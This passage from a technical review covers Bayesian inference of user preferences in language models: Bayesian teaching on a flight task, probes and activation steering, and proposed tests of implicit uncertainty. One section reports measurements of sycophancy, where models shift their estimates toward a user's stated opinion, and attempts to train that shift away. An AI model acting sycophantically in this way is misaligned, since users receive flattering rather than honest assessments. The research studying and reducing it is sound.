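which averages over the posterior for $z$. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains in-context learning (getting better at a task from examples in the prompt) in the same way. A Bayesian predictor is the one that adapts fastest on average to tasks from its training mixture, so training for good prediction favours networks that resemble one.

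Training only pushes a network towards this ideal. A Bayesian's predictions should not drift in a foreseeable direction. Starting from one half, the formula above moves to 0.67 or 0.33 with equal probability, and these average to one half. If $z$ is fixed, the order of the evidence also shouldn't matter. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, real language models pass such tests only partially, and reordering the examples in a prompt changes their predictions.

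To learn to infer a user's tastes, a network also needs training data in which a person's earlier choices help to predict later ones. It can't learn this from a preference dataset of single prompts with no record of each annotator's other votes.

### The flight-recommendation task

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses a task simple enough for exact Bayesian inference. A simulated user attaches a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to each of four features of a flight: departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A negative weight means the user prefers low values. This gives 624 possible users, excluding the one who is indifferent to all four features. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and learns which the user chose. The user always chooses the flight with the highest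 weighted sum of features.

The exact Bayesian assistant starts with all 624 users equally likely and rules out those who would have chosen differently. If the three flights differ only in price and the user takes the cheapest, the assistant rules out the 250 users who like high prices. The mean of the price weight moves from 0 to about −0.5 and its standard deviation falls from 0.71 to 0.41, while the other three weights stay as uncertain as before. The assistant then recommends whichever flight scores highest under the mean weights.

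Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned each of three language models in two ways, using 6,240 conversations for each. *Oracle teaching* trains the model to recommend the flight the user goes on to choose. *Bayesian teaching* trains it to recommend the flight the Bayesian assistant recommended, even when it was wrong. The table shows accuracy on new sets of flights after one round and after five. Guessing would give 33%.

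| Model | Untuned | Oracle teaching | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% to 37% | 50% to 61% | 57% to 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% to 38% | 48% to 62% | 57% to 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% to 37% | 43% to 53% | 55% to 68% |

The Bayesian assistant itself went from 58% to 81%, and people who took the assistant's role went from 39% to 47%.

Untuned Gemma learned nothing from the rounds, even when the conversation ran to 30 of them. A lack of beliefs was only part of its problem, because it was also bad at acting on preferences stated in its prompt. When Qiu and colleagues had it rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and applied the Bayesian assistant's decision rule to those ratings, accuracy rose to 48%. When they put the Bayesian assistant's conclusions about the user into the prompt and let Gemma make the recommendations, accuracy reached only 38%.

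### Why informed mistakes teach more than correct answers

A model learns more from a Bayesian assistant that is often wrong than from an oracle that is always right, because the oracle's answers depend on facts that are missing from the conversation. Suppose 70% of the possible users who fit the choices so far prefer flight 1 and 30% prefer flight 2. The Bayesian assistant might recommend flight 1 in every such conversation. It would be wrong for 30% of these users, but its recommendation would always follow from the evidence. The oracle recommends flight 1 in 70% of the conversations and flight 2 in the rest, and nothing in the text explains the difference. A model that sees each history about once can't tell which of the oracle's answers it could have worked out from the conversation.

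Taken together, correct answers do reflect the uncertainty. With unlimited data, log-loss would push an oracle-taught model towards the correct probabilities of 70% and 30%. The Bayesian teacher's advantage should therefore be largest when data are limited. However, Qiu and colleagues report no significant improvement from adding more examples, so limited data may not fully explain the advantage.

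They did rule out two other explanations. The first was that mistakes help simply by preventing overfitting. When they trained Gemma on oracle answers with 40% replaced by random wrong ones, roughly the Bayesian assistant's own error rate, its final accuracy was 45%, compared with 61% for ordinary oracle teaching. The second was that the model benefited from the teacher's correct assumption that all users are equally common. Final accuracy was still 66% with a teacher whose starting assumptions were the opposite of Gemma's.

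### Four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker

A model can recommend the right flights without computing anything like a posterior. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) therefore set four increasingly strict requirements in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*. The model must act as the Bayesian assistant would, encode the assistant's beliefs in its activations, use those beliefs when it recommends a flight, and turn them into choices by the correct rule. They tested the untuned and tuned models from Qiu and colleagues, mainly the Gemma ones, against these requirements.

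| Test | Bayesian-taught | Oracle-taught | Uninformative baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the assistant's recommendation | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Correlation with the assistant's uncertainty over the three flights | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Divergence of decoded beliefs from the assistant's (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 | About 0.66 |
| Correct response to an implanted belief | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
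| Agreement when the exact rule uses the decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

The first two rows concern behaviour. The order of earlier rounds did not affect either tuned model, as it should not for a user with fixed tastes. When wrong, the Bayesian-taught model gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, while the oracle-taught model gave them 48% and 26%.

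For the third row, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's activations. Each probe's target was the assistant's probabilities for the five possible values of one weight. In both tuned models, the probes could recover these probabilities starting around the middle layers. In the untuned model, they did little better than assuming all five values were equally likely. Probes could also predict the size of the latest belief update, with a correlation of 0.59 in the Bayesian-taught model and 0.53 in the oracle-taught one.

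The model may not use the information a probe can read when it answers, so the fourth row comes from an intervention. Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the activations from 500 conversations in which the assistant was most confident of, say, a preference for short flights. They blended this average into the model's activations during a different conversation. The model should change its recommendation exactly when the assistant would, given the new belief. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 0.5.

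The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77, and a random change of the same size had almost no effect. The oracle-taught model scored 0.52, which suggests that it hardly uses the beliefs it encodes, but the comparison isn't quite fair because Tsvilodub and colleagues chose the layers and strength of the intervention to suit the Bayesian-taught model. Implanting the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs in the oracle-taught model raised its score to 0.61, and the reverse swap lowered the Bayesian-taught model's score to 0.61. Better beliefs therefore explain part of the gap between the two models, and better use of those beliefs seems to explain the rest.

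The last row supports the same conclusion. Feeding the decoded beliefs into the assistant's exact decision rule improved agreement by 0.09 for the oracle-taught model but only 0.02 for the Bayesian-taught one, which was already using nearly all the information the probes could decode.

The behavioural advantage of Bayesian teaching also appeared in Llama and Qwen. The intervention had a weaker effect in Llama and was close to chance in Qwen, so the evidence that models use their beliefs comes mostly from Gemma.

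### What the user wants, and how sure the model is

Most of these tests measure the model's best guess about the user more than its uncertainty. Since a flight's reward is linear in the user's weights, the best recommendation depends only on the posterior mean. An assistant certain that the price weight is −0.5 recommends the same flights as one that thinks −1 and 0 are equally likely.

The correlation of 0.61 has the same limitation. It compares how evenly the model and the assistant spread their probabilities over three flights, and the assistant's spread depends on how close the flights' expected rewards are. Those rewards can be close because the assistant has little evidence about the user, or because it knows the user well and the user would like two flights equally. In Bayesian teaching, the assistant also always names a single flight, so a model that imitated it perfectly would be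 fully confident every time. Some of the model's apparent uncertainty may just reflect the difficulty of predicting which flight the assistant will name when the expected rewards are close.

The implanted beliefs were extreme, such as certainty that the user prefers short flights, so they tested the direction of a belief but not how uncertain it was. Only the probes measured whole distributions. When Tsvilodub and colleagues made some of the user's choices random, the decoded beliefs became narrower than the assistant's, and so overconfident in a case where caution matters. The researchers suspect that the probes caused this, because they had been trained only on noise-free conversations.

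Qiu and colleagues provide some behavioural evidence about the width of a model's beliefs. A choice between flights reveals more when they differ in one feature than when they differ in several, so a Bayesian should learn more from it. Untuned Gemma showed no sensitivity to this difference, oracle-taught Gemma showed some, and Bayesian-taught Gemma showed considerably more.

### From flights to preference tuning

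These models learned by supervised fine-tuning on a small artificial task, which is very different from learning from human feedback. But the training objective doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Qiu and colleagues also trained Gemma with DPO, using the Bayesian assistant's recommendation as the chosen answer and a random other flight as the rejected one. Final accuracy was 66%, a little below the 76% from supervised training. The source of the labels made the difference. They came from an algorithm that tracked exactly how much the conversation had revealed, a standard human annotators don't normally use to judge replies.

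Ordinary post-training had not given Gemma this ability. The version with only pretraining scored 36% on the flight task and the instruction-tuned version 37%.

The learned skill carried over to other tasks. Without further training, Bayesian-taught Gemma reached 66% on hotels and 73% on real products from a shopping site, compared with 37% and 54% for the untuned model. When 500 people played the user, the untuned models did well from the start but didn't improve over the rounds. Human tastes are predictable enough for a general guess to work, though it fails for a user who wants something unusual. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) gives the example of assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

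The tuned models even outperformed the exact assistant with human users, whose choices often contradicted their stated preferences. The exact assistant assumes every choice matches the user's preferences, so one careless choice can permanently rule out the true ones.

These models all date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are better at inference from evidence in a prompt. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a table of past cases and had them estimate a probability and make a decision with stated costs. On the simplest versions, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no errors when they reasoned first. With five features per case, the models made errors, mostly in the probabilities. An explicit table is easier to learn from than a user's scattered choices.

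Sun and colleagues separate errors in a model's beliefs from errors in how it acts on them by comparing three actions: the best one given the true probability, the best one given the model's stated probability, and the one the model took. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a user wants a warning, and the loss is 2 for an unwanted warning and 8 for a missing one. Warning has an expected loss of 1.4 and silence 2.4. A model that puts the chance at 10% should stay silent based on that estimate, which raises the expected loss by 1. If it warns anyway, it makes the right choice despite the wrong belief.

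They found that rewarding Qwen3-8B only for good decisions during reinforcement learning reliably improved its decisions but barely improved its stated probabilities. Much of the benefit disappeared when the model had to state a probability before acting, which suggests that it had learned a shortcut from the evidence to the action. Preference tuning also rewards outputs rather than beliefs, so it would probably allow the same kind of shortcut. An assistant could learn to give answers that suit common kinds of users without representing how sure it is about the current user's preferences.

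### Is in-context learning a Kalman filter?

*Filtering Beats Fine-Tuning* (Kiruluta, 2026) proposes that learning within a prompt follows the same filter that Ollivier found in natural gradient training. The model behaves as if its weights were $\theta_0 + B x_t$, where $\theta_0$ is frozen, $B$ is a fixed set of directions and $x_t$ is a short vector describing the current task. Each token is a noisy observation of $x_t$ and adds its information to a precision matrix. A few informative tokens can shrink the covariance quickly, which would explain why a few examples are often enough.

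If language models worked this way, a user's tastes could be part of $x_t$ and the model would maintain a covariance for them. But Kiruluta states that the theory does not assume transformers perform Bayesian updates internally. One of the two small experiments runs a Kalman filter on artificial regression data, and the other attaches one to a frozen transformer. In both, the covariance is part of the filter Kiruluta supplied, and neither experiment tests whether a transformer's own activations contain one.

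The paper's main theorem, that the covariance shrinks exponentially, is also stronger than its proof supports. The proof shows only that the covariance's inverse, the precision, grows by at least a fixed amount over each stretch of text. If the precision starts at 1 and gains 1 per stretch, the variance after ten stretches is 1/11, whereas halving the variance each time would give 1/1,024. If the task drifts, the variance eventually stops falling.

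Experiments by Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that the flight model gathers evidence from the whole conversation and doesn't maintain a running estimate as a filter does. A filter updates its belief after each round and then no longer needs the earlier messages. When the researchers blocked the model's attention so that it could only work this way, its agreement with the Bayesian assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56. When they instead made it combine all the rounds at the end, agreement fell to 0.68. Both methods give the same posterior for a user with fixed tastes, so these results aren't evidence against Bayesian inference.

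### Sycophancy against a Bayesian standard

A model that infers what a user wants can misuse the inference by telling the user what they want to hear. This sycophancy is hard to measure because a user's opinion is also evidence, and a rational listener should often move towards it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates sycophancy from rational updating by having models estimate a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third party's opinion, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether behaviour was acceptable in a given culture. The table shows average shifts in log-odds towards the stated opinion.

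| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Extra shift when it is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

If both models started at 50%, the extra shift would take Llama to 76% and Claude to 52%. The third-party condition is only a rough control, since a user may know more about their own situation than a stranger does.

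The second measure checks whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Atwell and colleagues elicit the model's prior for a claim, then the probability it gives to a piece of evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. Suppose these are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3. Bayes' rule then requires a posterior of 0.67. A model that states 0.60 has under-reacted to the evidence, and if the user's opinion then pushed it to 0.67, the error would disappear by accident. A model that states 0.75 has over-reacted, and a push in the same direction would increase its error. For GPT-4o mini, the user's opinion raised the average error by 0.097 where the model had over-reacted and lowered it by 0.104 where it had under-reacted. But the required posterior doesn't count the user's opinion as evidence, so a justified response to a well-informed user can also register as an error.

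When a user says "I think this was immoral," that is weak evidence about morality but strong evidence about the user's views. A good assistant would update its beliefs about the user a lot and its beliefs about morality only a little. These tests measure beliefs of the second kind, so they can detect when a user's wishes influence a model's view of the world, but not whether the model has understood those wishes.

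Atwell and colleagues also tried to train the bias out of Llama 3.2 1B, using supervised training and a version of DPO in which the preferred answer is the one closer to the model's own Bayesian posterior. The extra shift for a user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12 with supervised training and to 0.41 with DPO. But the shift for a third party's opinion rose from −0.04 to 0.66 with supervised training and to 0.29 with DPO. The tuned models therefore treated users and third parties more alike, partly because they deferred more to third parties.

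## How could implicit uncertainty be measured?

Most of the experiments described so far measured accuracy, calibration or speed, and a model can improve on all three without tracking how much evidence it has about people's preferences. A direct test needs a setting where the experimenter knows how uncertain the model should be. Researchers have run several parts of the experiment proposed below separately, mostly for other purposes.

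### A setting with a known answer

Simulated annotators vote on pairs of answers to, say, 400 kinds of question. The experimenter writes each annotator's reward function, and the Bradley-Terry model turns rewards into votes. All the annotators have the same preferences on some kinds of question, while on others half of them prefer the opposite of what the other half prefers. Each kind receives a random number of votes, from 0 to 1,000. The quantity to learn is the log-odds that a randomly chosen annotator prefers answer A.

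In the first stage, the learner is a reward model with frozen embeddings and a linear output layer of a few hundred weights, small enough that a sampling program can compute the posterior almost exactly. In the second stage, the learner is a small transformer with all layers trained, using DPO as well as reward modelling. Computing a reference posterior for the transformer takes a lot of compute, but the organisers of the 2021 competition mentioned earlier showed that it can be done for small networks.

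Each stage includes single-pass runs with SGD, AdamW and online natural gradient descent, the last using Ollivier's learning rate. The natural-gradient runs are mainly there to check the tests. In the linear stage, natural gradient descent is a Kalman filter, so if it fails a test even though its covariance matches that of the reference posterior, the test is probably flawed.

The training run in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* resembles part of this design. It used AdamW to tune a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on votes simulated by a reward model, which was built on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. But the simulator gives each answer a single reward, so it doesn't represent annotators with different tastes. The tuned model is also far too large to compute a reference posterior for. Zhou and Biyik used much smaller networks, but they tested methods designed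 to represent uncertainty.

### Same split, more votes

The simplest test varies the number of votes while keeping them evenly split. Suppose each kind of question has its own direction in parameter space, with a prior variance of 1 for the reward gap. The table shows how the posterior variance should fall as votes are added, and how far one more vote for A should move the estimated gap. Gradient descent uses the fixed step size of 0.8 from the earlier example.

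| Evenly split votes | Posterior variance | Shift after one more vote, Kalman filter | Shift after one more vote, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.44 |

The shift is a convenient measure because it doesn't require access to curvature or optimiser statistics. The experimenter trains on one extra vote, using the same learning-rate setting in every row, and records the change. The same test works for other candidates, such as Adam's average or a probe's output. A measure that tracks the posterior variance should fall about 250-fold from the first row to the last.

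That other quantity could easily be the number of training steps, since more votes usually mean more updates. To rule this out, one can compare 1,000 votes used once with 100 votes used ten times. The number of updates is the same, but the posterior variance is 0.004 with 1,000 votes and 0.04 with 100. A further check is needed for Adam because its average reflects each question's share of the votes. If the whole dataset grows tenfold and every question keeps its share, the posterior variances fall by up to a factor of ten, while Adam's average should barely change.

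### Divided people and missing votes

The next test compares questions that have 1,000 evenly split votes with questions of a kind that nobody has labelled, using pairs for which the model predicts 50% on both. A measure of epistemic uncertainty should be high for the unlabelled questions and low for the evenly split ones. *JUCAL* (2026), a method for calibrating ensembles, relies on the same distinction as PreferenceEKF. It attributes uncertainty to chance when all members predict about 50%, and to missing data when members are sure of opposite outcomes.

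A measure that only detects unfamiliar text could also pass this test, because the model may be less familiar with the unlabelled questions, which tuning never included. Repeating the experiment with new random draws removes part of the problem, because each kind of question is then labelled in some runs and not in others, so peculiarities of wording average out. The experimenter can remove the rest by adding a third group of questions, whose answers the model learns to predict as ordinary text during tuning, with no votes attached. A measure of uncertainty about preferences should stay high for this group, while a measure of familiarity would treat it like the labelled questions.

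### Does Adam's saved state predict the spread across models?

Adam's average of squared gradients, $v$, gives a predicted variance for the reward gap on a held-out pair:

$$\hat{s}^2 = \sum_j \frac{g_j^2}{\lambda + N B v_j}$$

Here $g_j$ is the gradient of the reward gap with respect to weight $j$, $\lambda$ is the prior precision, $N$ is the number of votes and $B$ is the batch size. Multiplying by $NB$ restores the count that the average leaves out. The experimenter then trains perhaps 50 models independently and measures how much their reward gaps vary on the same pairs. This is feasible for small networks, since Mingard and colleagues trained up to a million copies of a small network.

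If the saved state tracks uncertainty, a log-log plot of measured against predicted variance should have a slope near 1 and lie close to the line of equality. A slope near 1 on a line that is too high or too low would mean that $v$ ranks pairs correctly but has the wrong scale. If $v$ contains no useful information, the predictions should be no better than those made with the same $v$ for every weight.

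That last comparison matters because the gradients $g_j$ can produce a correlation by themselves. Pairs with large gradients tend to have a large predicted variance and a large spread across models, whatever values $v$ contains. The experimenter should also shuffle the values of $v$ among the weights, and count only the improvement over both baselines as evidence.

If the prediction fails, there are two possible causes besides the missing correlations between weights. Li, Dangel and colleagues explain that $v$ includes gradients computed at older values of the weights, and that it uses real labels, which bias it as an estimate of the Fisher information. To check for these, one can freeze the final weights, draw simulated votes from the model's predictions and recompute the squared gradients. If the new values predict the spread and the saved ones don't, the diagonal approximation was good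 enough and Adam's averaging caused the failure.

The spread across models is itself an imperfect measure of uncertainty. As with the ensembles discussed earlier, each model needs its own resample of the votes and its own initial guesses. Even then, the models can agree on a wrong answer. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) tested several methods on a large dataset with fine detail that the models failed to fit. The models in the ensemble converged on the same wrong prediction, and the ensemble's estimate of uncertainty was low. In the linear stage of this experiment, the reference posterior is available, so both the saved state and the spread can be checked against it.

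### Two heads from an unknown coin

A fair coin and a coin of unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads next. They differ over two flips. For the fair coin, the chance of two heads is 1/4. If the unknown coin's probability of heads, $\theta$, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the chance is

$$\int_0^1 \theta^2 \, d\theta = \frac{1}{3}$$

The chance of two heads is 1/3 rather than 1/4 because a first head is evidence that the coin favours heads, which raises the chance of a second to 2/3. In general, the chance of two heads is the squared mean of $\theta$ plus the variance of $\theta$. The difference between 1/3 and 1/4 is the variance of the flat prior, 1/12.

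The same applies to votes for answer A from randomly chosen people:

| What the learner has to go on | Next vote is for A | Next two are for A | Next ten are for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty that the split is even | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 100 evenly split votes | 1/2 | 0.252 | about 1 in 680 |
| No votes, flat prior | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 in 11 |

A test can separate these rows if it scores several votes together, but not if it scores one vote at a time, however much data it has.

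Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, built a class of networks around this idea. Asked about two labels for the same ambiguous drawing, which might be a rabbit or a duck, an ordinary network can only multiply its two separate predictions, so it treats every case like the fair coin. An epistemic neural network takes an extra random input $z$ and averages over it after multiplying:

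$$P(y_1, \dots, y_k) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{k} p(y_i \mid x_i, z)\Big]$$

If $z$ has no effect on the predictions, the result is again the fair coin. If half the values of $z$ make the network predict a rabbit with certainty and the other half a duck, the two labels always agree, so more data should resolve the uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove that good predictions of single labels can still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, whereas good enough joint predictions lead to nearly optimal decisions.

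Their own design, the epinet, is a small network attached to an existing one. Part of it is random and never trained, which makes the output vary with $z$ before any data arrive. The trained part adjusts this variation as data arrive. On ImageNet, an image network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, and had fewer parameters than two of those networks. Its predictions for single images hardly changed, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the improvement.

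Researchers have since used epistemic networks to choose which preferences to collect. The best method in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) sampled answers for comparison according to each answer's probability of being the best. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* generates 16 answers to each prompt and selects for comparison the pair for which its 100 alternative reward scores imply the most varied vote probabilities. For a prompt about a comment's sentiment, the least informative pair by this measure was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

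With fewer than 20,000 votes, this method matched a standard pipeline that had 200,000. But the standard pipeline collected all its votes on answers from the untuned model, while the new method kept updating both models as votes came in. A version with these updates but no uncertainty estimate also beat the standard pipeline, so the uncertainty estimate accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in votes. The results are win rates, which don't measure how good the joint predictions were.

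An ordinary tuned model has no extra input $z$, but its training algorithm still implies a joint prediction. The experimenter records the predicted probability $p$ of a vote for A, trains on one such vote, and records the new probability $p'$. The implied chance of two votes for A is $p\,p'$, which exceeds that of two independent votes by

$$p\,(p' - p)$$

In the vote example, this excess is about 0.049 for the Kalman filter before any votes and 0.002 after 100 evenly split votes. For gradient descent with a fixed step, it is about 0.049 in both cases, and the joint predictions after 100 votes are the same as before any votes.

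Johnson and colleagues use the same expression differently. They train a model on two independent labels per item and let it see one label while predicting the other. If the model can already predict the distribution of labels, seeing one label shouldn't help it predict the other. They prove that the excess equals the variance of the true probability around the model's prediction, as long as the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated. This variance also includes errors from failing to distinguish different questions, and more votes of the same kind might never remove those errors. Their method trains the model to report uncertainty, so it would be a benchmark for explicit tracking in the proposed experiment.

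For preferences, the two votes must come from different people. If half the population firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B, two votes by the same person on this pair always agree. The chance that both are for A is then 1/2, even when the split is known exactly. A model could therefore get the joint prediction right by representing people's tastes, without any uncertainty about the population.

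The comparisons should also be related to each other. Osband and colleagues note that when inputs have many dimensions, a very large random sample may be needed to reveal a difference between good and bad joint predictions. The test is much more sensitive if it uses groups of similar questions, where one vote is informative about the next.

### The martingale test

Learning within a conversation needs a different test. Let $p_n$ be the probability a model gives to a vote for A after reading $n$ votes. Its predictions satisfy the martingale property if

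$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_{n+k} \mid \text{first } n \text{ votes}\big] = p_n$$

for every $k$, where the average is over further votes drawn from the model's own predictions. This is the earlier requirement that a Bayesian's predictions shouldn't drift in a foreseeable direction.

Predictions within a single run should change, though, which lets us measure width even in a model that only predicts the next vote. If the property holds, the predictions in each run settle at some limit, and the limits from many runs form a posterior. For a learner that starts from a flat prior, the spread of these limits matches the posterior widths in the opening example.

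*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) ran this test with coin flips. Given 50 flips in the prompt, most models stayed within the expected range while generating 25 more. GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more common when the models generated 100 flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the test with numbers drawn from a bell curve.

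They also ran an in-context version of the vote-count test by giving the models increasing numbers of fair coin flips. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few flips. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 model came closer to the correct rate.

In a more recent test with ordinary questions, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift. Kim and colleagues point out that settling is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove that the property holds.

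Even the full property would be weak evidence of uncertainty, because a model that predicts 50% whatever it reads satisfies it with a width of zero. Similarly, in training, the average step of plain gradient descent is zero at any learning rate if the votes come from the model's own predictions. For stronger evidence, the spread of the limits must also shrink at the rate of a posterior as real votes accumulate.

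A failure can also be misleading, because the order of the votes often affects a transformer's predictions when it shouldn't. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) traced this effect to positional encoding, the part of the network that represents each token's position in the text. Averaging the predictions over many orders of the same votes would reduce the effect.

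Running the test on the same model just before and just after preference tuning would show what the tuning contributes. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the largest GPT-3 model, but those models differ in many other ways.

### Changing the uncertainty to see what the model does

The tests so far could find a width that has no effect on behaviour. To look for an effect, give the tuned transformer a choice: name the answer that most people prefer, or pay a small fee for ten more votes. After a 600 to 400 split, more votes are a waste of money. After a 6 to 4 split, there is still about a one in four chance that the majority prefers the other answer. (Offering the model a question to its user would be less revealing, because even a perfectly known split leaves that user's own preference open.)

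The experimenter then looks for a direction along which the model's activations vary with the number of relevant votes, and shifts the activations along it. If the model uses this information, a shift towards "few votes" should make it buy more votes and hedge more, and a shift the other way should make it do less of both. If nothing changes, the direction may be a by-product that the model never uses.

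*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing a model's internal confidence changes how often it declines to answer factual questions. Gemma 3 27B could answer each multiple-choice question or abstain. The researchers subtracted the model's average activations on low-confidence questions from its average activations on high-confidence ones, then added or subtracted this difference while the model processed new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when pushed most strongly towards high confidence. A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to changes in the model's confidence in the available options and 26% to changes in how it used that confidence.

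This effect may partly result from how Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence. They subtracted the probability of abstaining from the probability of the best answer, so the direction they found could partly be a direct push towards the abstain option. Their test of an unaltered GPT-4o avoids this problem because it measured confidence when abstaining wasn't an option. That confidence predicted the model's later abstentions far better than the difficulty of the question did.

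Two other results show why a change in hedging isn't enough. In *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), adding an "ambiguity" direction led a model to describe a question about the current Dalai Lama's birth year as slightly ambiguous, although the word "current" makes clear which Dalai Lama is meant. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) finds that models respond to uncertainty labels inserted into their reasoning, but that their stated confidence rarely reflects their errors. So a model can react to uncertainty supplied from outside without producing an accurate signal of its own.

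The shifts should therefore stay within the range that occurs naturally. One could take the activations along the chosen direction from a case with ten votes and insert them into an otherwise identical case with 1,000. The model should then buy about as many votes as it does in the ten-vote case, which would show that the direction can influence the decision. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) adds a test of whether the direction is necessary, which is to erase it and see whether the behaviour disappears.

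### Keeping the probe from doing the calculation

A probe can output an accurate uncertainty estimate that the model never computed. Suppose the prompt contains a user's earlier choices, and the activations encode separate counts of votes for A and for B. A flexible probe could learn to compute a posterior variance from those counts. Even a linear probe could succeed by reading the position of the last token, since prompts with more votes are longer. Adding votes on unrelated questions to make every prompt the same length removes that shortcut.

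When the votes were used in training, a probe may memorise the vote count for each topic, such as 1,000 for recipes and none for legal questions, and store it in its own weights. To rule this out, researchers can train the probe on half the kinds of question and test it on the rest. Because the experiment assigned vote counts at random, the topic of a test question gives no clue to its count. The probe can then succeed only if fine-tuning affected the model's activations in a way that indicates vote counts consistently across topics.

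The same probe, retrained on the model from before tuning, should do no better than chance, because that model was not exposed to the votes. A probe trained on the tuned model, but with the vote counts shuffled among the questions, should also do no better than chance. If either probe beats chance on the held-out questions, information has leaked into the test.

It also helps to give the probe less to learn. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) builds directions for uncertainty from lists of words, using the model's own mapping from internal activations to vocabulary, without fitting anything to examples of right and wrong answers. It has separate directions for ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. For preferences, one could check whether a question with evenly split votes activates the "conflicting evidence" direction and a question with no labels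 activates the "missing information" direction. A negative result would be less informative than a positive one, since a model could represent the number of votes in a form that doesn't correspond to any such words.

Braun and colleagues also had to rule out answer length as an explanation. On three reasoning models, the number of tokens alone separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.71 for their full method. Among answers of similar length, the AUROC fell to 0.52 for token count, close to chance, but only to 0.69 for their method. Hedged answers also tend to be longer, so the proposed experiment would need to compare answers of similar length too.

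Finally, the information the probe decodes should affect the model's predictions. Chlon and colleagues tested this for the statistics they decoded by using activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another.
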